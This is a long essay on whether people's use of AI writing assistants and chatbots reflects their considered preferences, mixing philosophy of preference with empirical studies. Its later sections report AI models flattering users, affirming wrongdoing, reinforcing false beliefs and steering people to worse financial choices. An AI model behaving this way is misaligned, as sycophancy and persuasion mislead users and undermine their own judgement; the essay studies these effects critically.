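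But the offers were hypothetical, so nobody had to go without AI or got paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the work as a stated-preference study, with the risk that people would answer differently if the money were real. They also asked about all AI tools together. Someone who needs a chatbot for her job might refuse $500 to go without all of them, even if she dislikes the drafts in her messaging app. A high price also doesn't show that she endorses her use of AI, since a smoker might demand a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes and still wish he had never started.

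### Users with worries who carry on

People who really object to AI can stop using it, and some do. Waite (2026), in *Is it finally time to boycott ChatGPT?*, reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT in the United States jumped 295% on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to let the US Department of War use its technology in classified systems. We can't tell from the percentage how many users left, but the jump makes it reasonable to ask why other people with complaints stay.

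In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users, through video diaries and long interviews between April and June 2025. Most commonly, participants felt greater agency, meaning the ability to shape their own lives. Charmaine, in Singapore, thought AI's help with emails and meetings had earned her more respect from male colleagues and better pay. Rhonda, an American business owner, kept using a chatbot that had promised her an investor presentation and then failed ten hours before the meeting. She felt it had helped her in much bigger ways, including leaving a religious cult.

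Many participants were also worried. Travis was relieved to have help with data analysis, but he had caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and was afraid of "getting dumb". Others feared dependence or job losses. At the time of the interviews, though, they didn't think these concerns outweighed the agency they felt they had gained, and they didn't plan to change how they used AI.

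In some ways this is better evidence than a count of taps, because these people had thought about the drawbacks and still wanted to continue. It suggests that Ruth might complain about the assistant and still want to keep it after weighing everything. But this evidence comes from interviews, so anyone who relies on it has accepted that what people say is evidence of what they want.

It also comes from people recruited because they used chatbots heavily, which leaves out those who tried them and gave up. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Travis's decision to carry on depends partly on whether he is getting worse at arithmetic, and he could not tell that from how capable he felt.

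### The privacy paradox

Researchers had a similar argument about privacy long before chatbots. People say they value their privacy highly and then give away personal data for very little, a pattern known since 2007 as the privacy paradox. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a German experiment in which people could buy a DVD from either of two shops. One charged a euro less but asked for their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for their year of birth and favourite colour. Although 95% of the subjects said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all bought from the cheaper shop.

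Martin and Nissenbaum, in *Measuring Privacy*, sum up the sceptics' conclusion as "people care about privacy, but not that much". The law professor James Cooper gives a good reason for this view. Surveys show that privacy has value, as most things do, but a policymaker needs to know what people will give up for it. The same could be said about Ruth. Of course she would rather write her own messages if it took no time, but it does take time, and she keeps choosing the drafts.

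One reply is that biases and design distort what people do. Solove cites a study by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein in which people would pay only about $5 a month for privacy but wanted $80 to give it up. If the framing of the question can change the price that much, neither figure is simply what privacy is worth to them. The finding also calls for caution about estimates of AI's value, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only what people would accept to give AI up.

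Solove thinks this reply defeats the sceptics but doesn't go far enough. In his view there is no paradox, because the DVD buyers were judging a risk in one situation, while their survey answers were about privacy in general. They may have thought that a shop bound by European privacy law was unlikely to use their date of birth to harm them. Someone who gives a retailer her address for a dollar would not sell it to a stalker for a dollar, and she can value control over her data even when she chooses to share some of it. Solove concludes that a choice in one context doesn't reveal how much a person values privacy overall.

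By the same reasoning, the drafts Ruth sends to her dentist show little about how much she values writing to her friends herself. Solove's point is less persuasive when someone makes the same choice in many contexts. If Ruth sent a draft for every apology and condolence, her sister could fairly ask how much Ruth cared about writing them herself. Even then, having a draft on the screen every time might explain much of the pattern.

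## What a considered preference is

Ruth's taps and her remark to her sister suggest opposite preferences, and either could mislead. A natural solution is to look for her considered preference, which is what she would prefer if she were informed and had time to think. Philosophers and economists have defined this idea in several ways. They disagree about how much information and thought it requires, and some doubt that a person always has a considered preference.

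### Rival accounts

In an essay collected in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for rational choice. Harsanyi thought that if we say someone wants what is bad for her, we can only mean that it conflicts with her own preferences at some deeper level, and he didn't intend the distinction as a licence for experts to overrule people.

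Ruth's manifest preference is to send the draft. Her true preference depends on facts she may not have, such as whether her friend can tell that an AI wrote the message and would mind. If the friend only wants a quick answer, a fully informed Ruth might send the draft with a clear conscience.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test in 1971, based on people's desires about their own desires. Someone may want to want to concentrate on her work. If she wants that desire to be the one she acts on, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes. His main example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. According to course notes from Pomona College,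 Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict's will is not free because it isn't the will he wants to have.

When Ruth talks to her sister, she is a very mild case of the unwilling addict. Before her sister asked, she was more like the wanton, at least about her messages, because she had no view about which desire should move her. Frankfurt's test is easy to apply because anyone can ask Ruth the question, and no other facts are needed. But the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and it is unclear why it should take priority over the others. If Ruth wants to be moved by the wish to write only because an article made her feel guilty, writing still counts as her considered preference under Frankfurt's test.

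Richard Brandt, another philosopher, argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it persists after a person has repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant information to mind. To apply this test, Ruth might picture her friend rereading the message in a hospital corridor, and then the bedtime story that the draft left time for.

Accounts like this have a difficulty, because a fully informed person has different needs. A LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times. Her fully informed self would already know the times, so she wouldn't want to look them up. Similarly, a Ruth who knew everything would have no reason to ask her friend how her father was. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for Ruth is what a fully informed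 Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want, and the adviser can want her to ask.

### Advisers who know too much

An adviser who knows everything about Ruth's options would have to know what living with each one is like. David Sobel, a critic of such accounts in the 1990s, argued that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgement of another. Ruth might find the drafts hollow after twenty years of writing every message herself, but if she had spent those years using drafts, she might think that writing by hand was a waste of an evening. These two versions of Ruth would give opposite advice, each based on experience of her own life.

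An adviser could try living one life, forgetting it, living the other and then remembering both. But crazy88 recounts that Sobel doubted the memories would preserve how each life had seemed at the time, and thought the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to perfection might also find an ordinary life so limited that she would advise ending it.

Connie Rosati added two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her work. First, Ruth may not care about what her adviser cares about, and then it is hard to see why the advice should bind her. Second, an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives might have to be so changeable that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

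One reply to Sobel replaces the single adviser with a parliament, in which simulated versions of a person, developed along different paths, vote and trade. The LessWrong post discusses this as a way for an AI to estimate what people value, so the parliament doesn't have to be perfect. Another post, *Against utilitarianism*, makes the related point that Sobel's argument seems to require an adviser who never errs. If some error is acceptable, the argument is much weaker.

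A simpler standard requires less than full information. Norlin notes that Rosati's objections apply to accounts that require full information, and that an account based on what a person is capable of knowing might escape them. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), Fumagalli also prefers a modest standard. He distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, from the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. The amount of information needed may vary with the person and the choice.

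On this view, Ruth could have a considered preference by the end of the month. She would need to find out what her friends think, notice how much time the drafts save, and think it over when she isn't in a hurry. But someone has to decide when she knows enough, and her answer could depend on the point they choose.

### Why reflection might carry authority

The argument for giving considered preferences more weight is that they are less likely to rest on mistakes. Satisfying a mistaken preference can fail to serve a person, as when someone reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. Information and time to think correct many mistakes, and they leave the person to judge by her own values rather than someone else's. If this is right, then when a hasty preference conflicts with a considered one, the considered one is usually the better guide to what would serve her.

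Thinking can introduce mistakes as well as remove them, as when Ruth plans on Sunday and forgets how tired she will be on Tuesday. Reflection can also change what people care about, and the new concerns aren't obviously more their own than the old ones.

The philosopher David Enoch has a more basic objection. We put a fresh battery in a watch so that it shows the correct time. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if things are good for Ruth because she wants them, Enoch sees no reason to improve her wants before consulting them. Someone who does so seems to believe already that what is good for her is independent of what she wants.

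Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends the practice, despite his own doubts about perfect advisers. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate and vary the order of the flavours, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the lingering taste of toothpaste. They don't need to know which flavour is best, or even believe that one is best apart from her liking it. Information likewise lets Ruth respond to what the drafts are really like. This is a good defence of giving people facts, but it helps less with Harsanyi's best state of mind, because someone still has to say whether calm detachment or worry about her father is the best state for judging a message to a friend.

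### The inner rational agent

The most damaging objection concerns what remains of people's preferences once their mistakes are removed. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) begins with choices that shift for no good reason. In one experiment it describes, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and more of them picked unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Both differences are hard to defend, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, or whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the mistake.

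Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found no such agent, and the economists who rely on it don't explain how it reasons.

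Their own example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, and who knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. These facts may still not determine whether health or enjoyment matters more today. If they don't, the SuperReasoner feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, as Joe does, and taking it is not a reasoning error. So even if we removed all of Joe's errors, we might not find a stable preference for cake or fruit.

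The same could be true of Ruth. Suppose she knows that her friend would be a little more touched by her own words, but that writing them would take ten minutes away from her time with her children. If her values don't settle how to weigh the two, the draft on the screen may determine what she chooses without overriding any hidden preference.

### Preferences made on request

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others reached a related conclusion, that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it instead of looking up one they already have. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a small chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Infante and colleagues point out in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that neither method of asking is obviously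 biased. Choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental operations, and nothing marks either as the source of the true preference.

Ruth's stated preference could depend heavily on how the question is worded. If her sister asks whether she would rather write her own messages, Ruth thinks about sincerity and says yes. If a survey asks whether she would like an extra ten minutes each evening, she thinks about her children and says yes to that too, answering honestly both times.

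The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that some cases are clear without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can say he really prefers fruit to cake. They answered that Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret not bringing enough money to buy it. He values small pleasures and spontaneity as well as his health. Asking him which of these reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

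Another defence, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, bases considered preferences on coherence rather than on the idea that correct reasoning goes on somewhere inside Joe. A person's purified preferences are those she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together and she otherwise changed as little as possible. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake, we can tell that something has to change without knowing how he came to think any of it. But there may be several equally small ways to make a person coherent. Joe could give up the cake or decide that staying healthy allows for cake on Fridays. The paper handles such problems by treating coherent preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for a person, not as what makes it good.

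Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe people as constructing their preferences from reasons and values. Ruth's answer may change with the question while her concerns (her friend's feelings, her children, her own tiredness) stay much the same. Her considered preference could then be the one she constructs when she considers more of those concerns at once, even if she didn't hold it before.

Infante and colleagues are right that correcting errors will not always reveal a complete ranking. Their argument is weaker against the claim that one of Ruth's answers may rest on fewer mistakes than another. They accept this in simple cases, such as households that pay more than they need to for identical energy. If Ruth gives the same answer whether she is tired or rested, alone or with her sister, and still gives it after learning what her friends think, it is reasonable to call that answer her considered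 preference. If her answers keep shifting, she may not have one, and an AI system that reported one would be making it up.

### Three hard cases

People may still prefer the easier option after reflection. Suppose Ruth asks her friends about the drafts, spends a week writing everything herself, and decides to go back to the assistant. The drafts are then her considered preference. Anyone who replies that she can't have thought hard enough is no longer trying to learn what she prefers. She could still be wrong about what is good for her. An all-knowing adviser might foresee that in ten years she will want to write a eulogy but be unable to, and might advise her to keep in practice.

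A second difficulty is that Ruth may say she would rather write her own messages because that is what a good friend would say. If she doesn't believe it, she has misreported her preference, and her answer doesn't count under any of the accounts. The case is harder if she has absorbed the respectable opinion and sincerely holds it. Her answer would then pass Frankfurt's test, but Harsanyi and Brandt would ask whether she would still give it after learning more and thinking it through. Her sister could ask whether she would still write the messages herself if nobody could ever tell the difference. A yes would suggest that the preference is her own, but a no would be harder to interpret, because Ruth may care that her friend knows she took the trouble. That is a good reason to write, and it is different from wanting to look respectable.

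In the third case, Ruth asks a chatbot to help her decide. Under Harsanyi's definition, accurate information from a chatbot is as good as the same information from a book. The coherence account also allows for help, such as a friend who notices that two of Ruth's attitudes conflict and suggests how to resolve them. A chatbot could do this well, for example by reminding her that she complained about the drafts in March and praised them in April.

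But there may be several equally reasonable ways to resolve the conflict, and the chatbot's suggestion could determine which one Ruth adopts. If she constructs her preference during the conversation, the chatbot has a part in it. A sycophantic model would agree with whatever she seemed to favour at the start, leaving her more confident without having learned anything. She could guard against this by asking again from the opposite starting point, or by asking a different model. If her conclusion changes with the opening question, it reflects the chatbot's behaviour more than her own preference. If her conclusion stays the same, the AI's involvement alone is not a good reason to discount it.

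### Sour grapes

So far Ruth's concerns have stayed fixed while she learned more about her options. But long use of an assistant may change the concerns themselves. Jon Elster, a social theorist, examined this kind of change in his essay for Sen and Williams's collection. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If we judge his welfare by his preferences, he loses nothing by going without. Yet he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them.

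Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. It reduces the frustration of wanting what one can't get, and it happens without the person's awareness. In deliberate character planning, by contrast, someone decides to want less and works at it, as the Stoics recommended. Adaptive preference formation also differs from manipulation. Rulers may benefit when their subjects are content with little, but in Elster's view the subjects adapt because frustration is hard to bear, not because adapting benefits the rulers. Likewise, a company may profit when users grow fond of a feature they first disliked, even if the company didn't plan the change.

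Unlike the fox who could not reach the grapes, Ruth is free to write her own messages. Her discomfort comes from doing something every day that she says she would rather not do. She could relieve it by giving up the drafts, but changing her opinion may be easier. After two years she might sincerely tell her sister that the drafts are better, and so endorse what she had once only gone along with.

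The letter to her aunt shows why this is difficult to judge. At first Ruth valued her own letter at 10 and the draft at 7, and she accepted the draft because writing took an effort of 4. Suppose that two years later she would take the draft even if writing were effortless, which means she now values it at least as highly as her own letter. Perhaps she has learned that her aunt loves the drafts, which raises their value. Perhaps using the drafts has left her out of practice, and her new valuation is accurate because her own letters really are worse. Or perhaps nothing about the letters has changed, and she has stopped caring about something she no longer does. She would give her sister the same answer in all three cases.

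Her earlier and later preferences alone can't show which of them should count. Elster makes this point with the Industrial Revolution. If people prefer the old way of life before industrialisation and the new one afterwards, he argues, their rankings alone give us no grounds for recommending either. Measuring how satisfied people are would allow a comparison, but he doesn't think satisfaction should always decide the matter, since people can become satisfied by giving up their ambitions. He thinks it also matters whether people formed their wants autonomously, though he admits he can't define an autonomous want.

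Later philosophers have paid more attention to what people adapt to. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum discusses poor women in India who were malnourished and lacked clean water, but saw nothing wrong with their conditions until a government programme gave them information. She concludes that contentment is a poor measure of how people are doing, and instead judges their situation by a list of central capabilities, including health, practical reason and relationships with others. She also accepts that adaptation is often healthy, as when children get over wanting to fly like birds.

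In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader is more reluctant to say that such people lack autonomy. She points out that a woman who accepts an unfair arrangement may be making the best bargain open to her. In her account, an adaptive preference calls for outside concern when it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed under bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up under better ones. Ruth's preference about her thank-you letters hardly meets that standard, but a preference for confiding in a chatbot might if it formed when the person had no one to talk to.

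### Telling learning from adaptation

Elster's main test is whether a changed preference reverses when the person's circumstances do. He considers a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city, moves, and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, he should still prefer it after going back to the country, but if he has merely got used to the city, he will get used to the country again. Ruth could switch the assistant off for two months. If she still missed the drafts at the end, that would be some evidence that she had learned their value.

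The test can fail in both directions. Elster notes that addiction can also be irreversible, so a lasting preference doesn't prove that someone has learned anything. Similarly, Ruth may have lost skill, and two months may not be enough for her to write as easily as she once did. And if she came to enjoy writing again, she might have learned something new about it in that time, so her preference for the drafts could have been well informed when she held it.

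Elster also suggests checking whether the person is free to do otherwise. If Ruth wants the drafts and knows that she could easily do without them, necessity hasn't shaped her want. This rules out sour grapes in the strict sense, but Elster says other disreputable mechanisms may still have shaped it. Ruth can also become less free to do without the drafts even though she can still switch them off, for example if her friends come to expect replies within a minute.

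Elster's third test, which he offers tentatively, is whether a ranking has reversed. When a person's options change, she may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she used to consider equal. But if she once preferred x to y and now prefers y to x, he suspects adaptation. The fox may turn away from the grapes, but this shouldn't reverse his preference for raspberries over strawberries.

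The test is too strict for Ruth's case. Her switch from preferring her own messages to preferring drafts counts as a reversal even if she had excellent reasons for it. The test works better when the new experience gives a person no information about the options being ranked. Elster's labourer reverses his ranking of different kinds of farming after moving to the city, though city life has taught him nothing new about farms. Similarly, if two years of using drafts led Ruth to prefer texting her oldest friend briefly over calling, reversing her earlier preference, it would be fair to ask what she could have learned about phone calls from the drafts.

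## Evidence that use and considered judgement diverge

Because Ruth is imaginary, we can specify both what she does and what she would think of it after a month's reflection. Researchers who study real users rarely know both. The best evidence would combine a record of what someone did with their own opinion of it, given after they had learned how it affected them. Most studies have the record but only a substitute for the opinion, such as an expression of regret, a complaint, a bad result or a general distrust of AI. Some of these substitutes are much better evidence of endorsement than others.

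### Regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that her colleagues are spying on her, judge whether her boyfriend is toxic or write her breakup message.

The researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript rarely reveals what the user values. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about her own health, but this disempowers the patient only if the doctor fails to act in what she considers her interest.

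Severe potential was rare, with the most common kind appearing in 0.076% of conversations. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard because a single step separates mild from moderate.

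The researchers also examined each conversation separately. If Ruth asked Claude for one message a day, they would see one small request in each conversation and miss the habit.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually happened. In 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, they found signs, such as expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. One cluster contained about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners, often regretting them immediately. The summary of this cluster gives typical phrases rather than exact quotations. In one, the user tells Claude, "you made me do stupid things", and in another the user wishes she had trusted her own instincts.

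Many of these messages had ended badly, for example with the recipient blocking the sender. People also regret disastrous messages they wrote themselves, so some of this regret may be about the result rather than the use of AI. But another typical complaint, that it felt "like playing someone else's game", is about the use of AI, and the sender could have made it even if the message had worked.

The 0.018% figure doesn't measure how often people regret sending AI-written messages. The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they missed anyone who felt it later and never mentioned it to Claude. Most of the conversations had nothing to do with personal messages, so the rate among people who send them must be higher. Nobody knows how many people sent a draft and were pleased with it.

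The researchers also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Where harm seemed to have happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted or made value judgements against their own values, but above average if they had adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are unsurprising, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those cases.

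The high ratings don't prove that people like being disempowered. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a different answer. Someone in distress may be grateful for any patient reply. A user may also press thumbs-up before sending the message, and a rating given after she knew the consequences would be more informative. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If people still had this desire after thinking about it, their ratings and considered judgement would agree.

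Regret is good evidence that someone doesn't endorse what she did, but a lack of regret is weak evidence that she does. In one cluster, again of about 50 cases, people came to hold false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or lost money. Most went on believing and expressed no regret. If we judged assistants by how many users regretted their advice, an assistant that deceived people thoroughly could do very well.

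### Showing people their own records

One way round this problem is to show people what they have been doing and then ask what they think of it. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, did this with people who take personal questions to ChatGPT and other large language models (LLMs). In their terms, someone uses AI as an oracle when she asks it to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or wording. The alternative is to ask for help in working it out herself. They give examples like these:

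| Task | Using AI as an oracle | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging conduct | "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
| Deciding | "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
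| Writing | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

Ruth's assistant writes the whole text, as an oracle would, except that she doesn't even have to ask.

The researchers used a language model to sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, one from 2023 and 2024 and a much smaller one from 2026. When people asked personal questions about someone's feelings or about right and wrong, they wanted a verdict more than 90% of the time. When they asked for help with a decision or a piece of writing, they wanted a verdict about half the time.

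To find out what users thought of such habits, Cheng and colleagues recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. The participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that classified 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. They shared only the classifications with the researchers. The share of messages that used AI as an oracle rose steadily over that period.

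Before seeing any results, participants said how they thought they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. As a group, they ranked asking AI for a decision fourth, but it was the most common use in the data. They ranked asking it to lay out different perspectives second, but it was the second least common. People in the email study had also misjudged their use of AI, though their mistake was about why they wanted its help.

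Such mistakes can make people's approval of their own AI use less informative. Suppose a man approves of his chatbot use because he thinks he mostly asks for other points of view, when he mostly asks what to do. His approval is weak evidence that he would endorse how he actually uses it.

The tool then showed participants charts of their use, illustrated with their own messages. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another "felt a little gross" about asking the AI what to do more often than asking it for help working things out.

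When the researchers asked participants how much AI they would ideally use, 23 said they were using more than they would like, 25 about the right amount, and 4 less than they would like. Participants were also asked to name one change they would make. The most common answer, from 19 people, was to rely on AI less as an oracle, while 7 wanted to expand their use and 6 planned no change.

According to the paper's abstract, people "express dissatisfaction with this behavior" after seeing the analysis. Many participants did, but fewer than half said they used AI too much, and that question was about AI use in general. For the 25 who were content with the amount, use and judgement still agreed after they had seen the figures. They resemble the heavy users who told interviewers that AI had increased their agency. But a company that used message counts to judge what people wanted would have been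 wrong about the other 23.

These answers are much better evidence of what people endorse than a usage log is, because participants were judging their own habits with accurate information in front of them. But they answered soon after seeing the charts, and an uncomfortable first reaction may not last. The wording may also have encouraged that reaction. The researchers took care not to suggest any harms of AI use, yet they labelled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". The first label is unflattering, and fewer participants might have felt uneasy if it had said "Give me a straight answer".

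The study also had no comparison group, and it didn't check whether the 19 people who planned to change did so. Of the 139 eligible people, 87 didn't finish. Those who did may have been unusually curious or worried about their use of AI.

Some comments suggest the same habit can mean different things to different people. One participant asks AI to make decisions when she is under stress and works things out for herself again when life is calmer. She might well endorse that arrangement. Another said that asking AI to help him think for himself "never felt like an option". He seems to have been acquiescing, like Ruth.

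Cheng and colleagues also trained four small language models to give fewer verdicts and more help with thinking, then showed 200 people answers from before and after the training. People chose the original answers when asked for their immediate preference, but the new ones when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation". The researchers present this as a discrepancy between what people like immediately and what supports independent reasoning.

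This is a conflict between two preferences only if the same people also wanted to develop their own interpretation. Someone can agree that the stairs would be better for her fitness and still want to take the lift, even after thinking it over. The 52 people who shared their histories provide some indirect evidence. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between being helped to reach their own conclusions and being told what to do, 22 leaned towards being helped, and 6 towards being told.

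### Approval of flattering advice

Regret and informed dissatisfaction are users' own judgements about their use of AI, so they are direct evidence of whether users endorse it. Other studies measure effects that the researchers consider bad. Those effects are evidence against endorsement only if users would agree that they are bad, and users often haven't been asked.

Myra Cheng, the first author of the oracle study, also led the experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Her team first tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters in 51% of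 cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The AI endorsed what some of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. People who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

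In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the forum and read a single reply. The effects on how right they felt were larger (43% and 62%) than in the live conversations (25%). In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

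The experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The flattered participants also may not have ended up worse off. The forum had judged the imaginary disputes, but nobody established who was at fault in the 800 real ones. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and an AI that talked them into apologising would not have helped them.

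Participants' opinions of the flattering AI show how approval can rest on a mistake. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", though the researchers had set it up to take their side. If someone wants to return to a flattering adviser because she thinks it is impartial, her preference depends on a false belief, and Harsanyi would not count it as a true preference.

The experiments show that people approve of advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship, but they didn't test whether people would still approve after learning that the AI had been set to agree with them. The researchers could have told participants this and then asked again whether they wanted to use the AI. Some would probably have lost interest. Others might have said that they knew perfectly well what they were getting, and that after a row with a sister they just wanted someone on their side.

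A model's behaviour can also affect how much people defer to it. In the oracle study, Cheng and colleagues reanalysed three weeks of conversations between 1,015 people and chatbots. The original researchers had randomly assigned each person an agreeable chatbot, a challenging one or a balanced one. People used the agreeable chatbot as an oracle in 5.4% of messages and the challenging one in 5.5%, compared with 4.4% for the balanced one. Over the three weeks, the share rose among people with the agreeable chatbot but did not rise significantly among those with the balanced one.

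One extra message in a hundred is a small difference. But because the assignment was random, one group is unlikely to have wanted more verdicts from the start. The chatbots' behaviour produced at least some of the extra requests. A company that concluded from these requests that its users had always wanted verdicts would have overlooked its own chatbot's influence on them.

### Advice that is simply wrong

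Factual questions have correct answers, whereas people can disagree about what counts as a good result in a quarrel between sisters. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. When AI was available, participants almost stopped declining. They gave correct answers about a third as often as people without AI, but their confidence nearly doubled.

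The participants were trying to answer correctly, so they would surely agree that the outcome was bad. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without it. So some of their acceptance had been careless, in that they could do better when they had a reason to. The experiments don't measure how good AI advice is in general, because the researchers chose questions on which it failed. But they suggest a problem with asking users whether AI has helped them, because people who judge by how confident they feel may say yes when the advice has made their answers worse.

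In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two imaginary index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but less.

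Hardly anyone who understood the two funds would endorse buying the worse one, so a bad outcome here is fairly good evidence that the choice went against the investor's considered judgement. We can infer this because we can safely assume that investors want more money rather than less, but we can't be as sure what Ruth wants. If her drafts led to shorter phone calls with her friends, she might consider that a loss or be relieved.

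The chatbot also helped people choose the better fund when it promoted that one. Even an investor who accepted that advice without much thought would have had no reason to complain. People who accept advice this way can end up with what they would have chosen on reflection, but in these experiments whether they did depended largely on what the chatbot promoted.

### Distrust that makes little difference

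Some people say they don't trust AI and then follow its advice anyway. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 801 people in one of their imaginary-dispute experiments. They told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written all the replies. People who thought they were reading AI advice rated it lower in quality and trusted it less, but the advice had no less effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

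Investment experiments have produced a similar mismatch. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 participants made investment decisions with money at stake after receiving recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one of the experiments could choose their adviser, most chose the professional.

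People who prefer human advisers in general may still willingly accept a particular piece of advice from an AI, so following such advice doesn't show that AI influences them against their will. Similarly, a patient may prefer her own doctor and still take what a stranger prescribes because it seems right for her illness. If she later learned that the prescription was a good one, she would be glad she took it.

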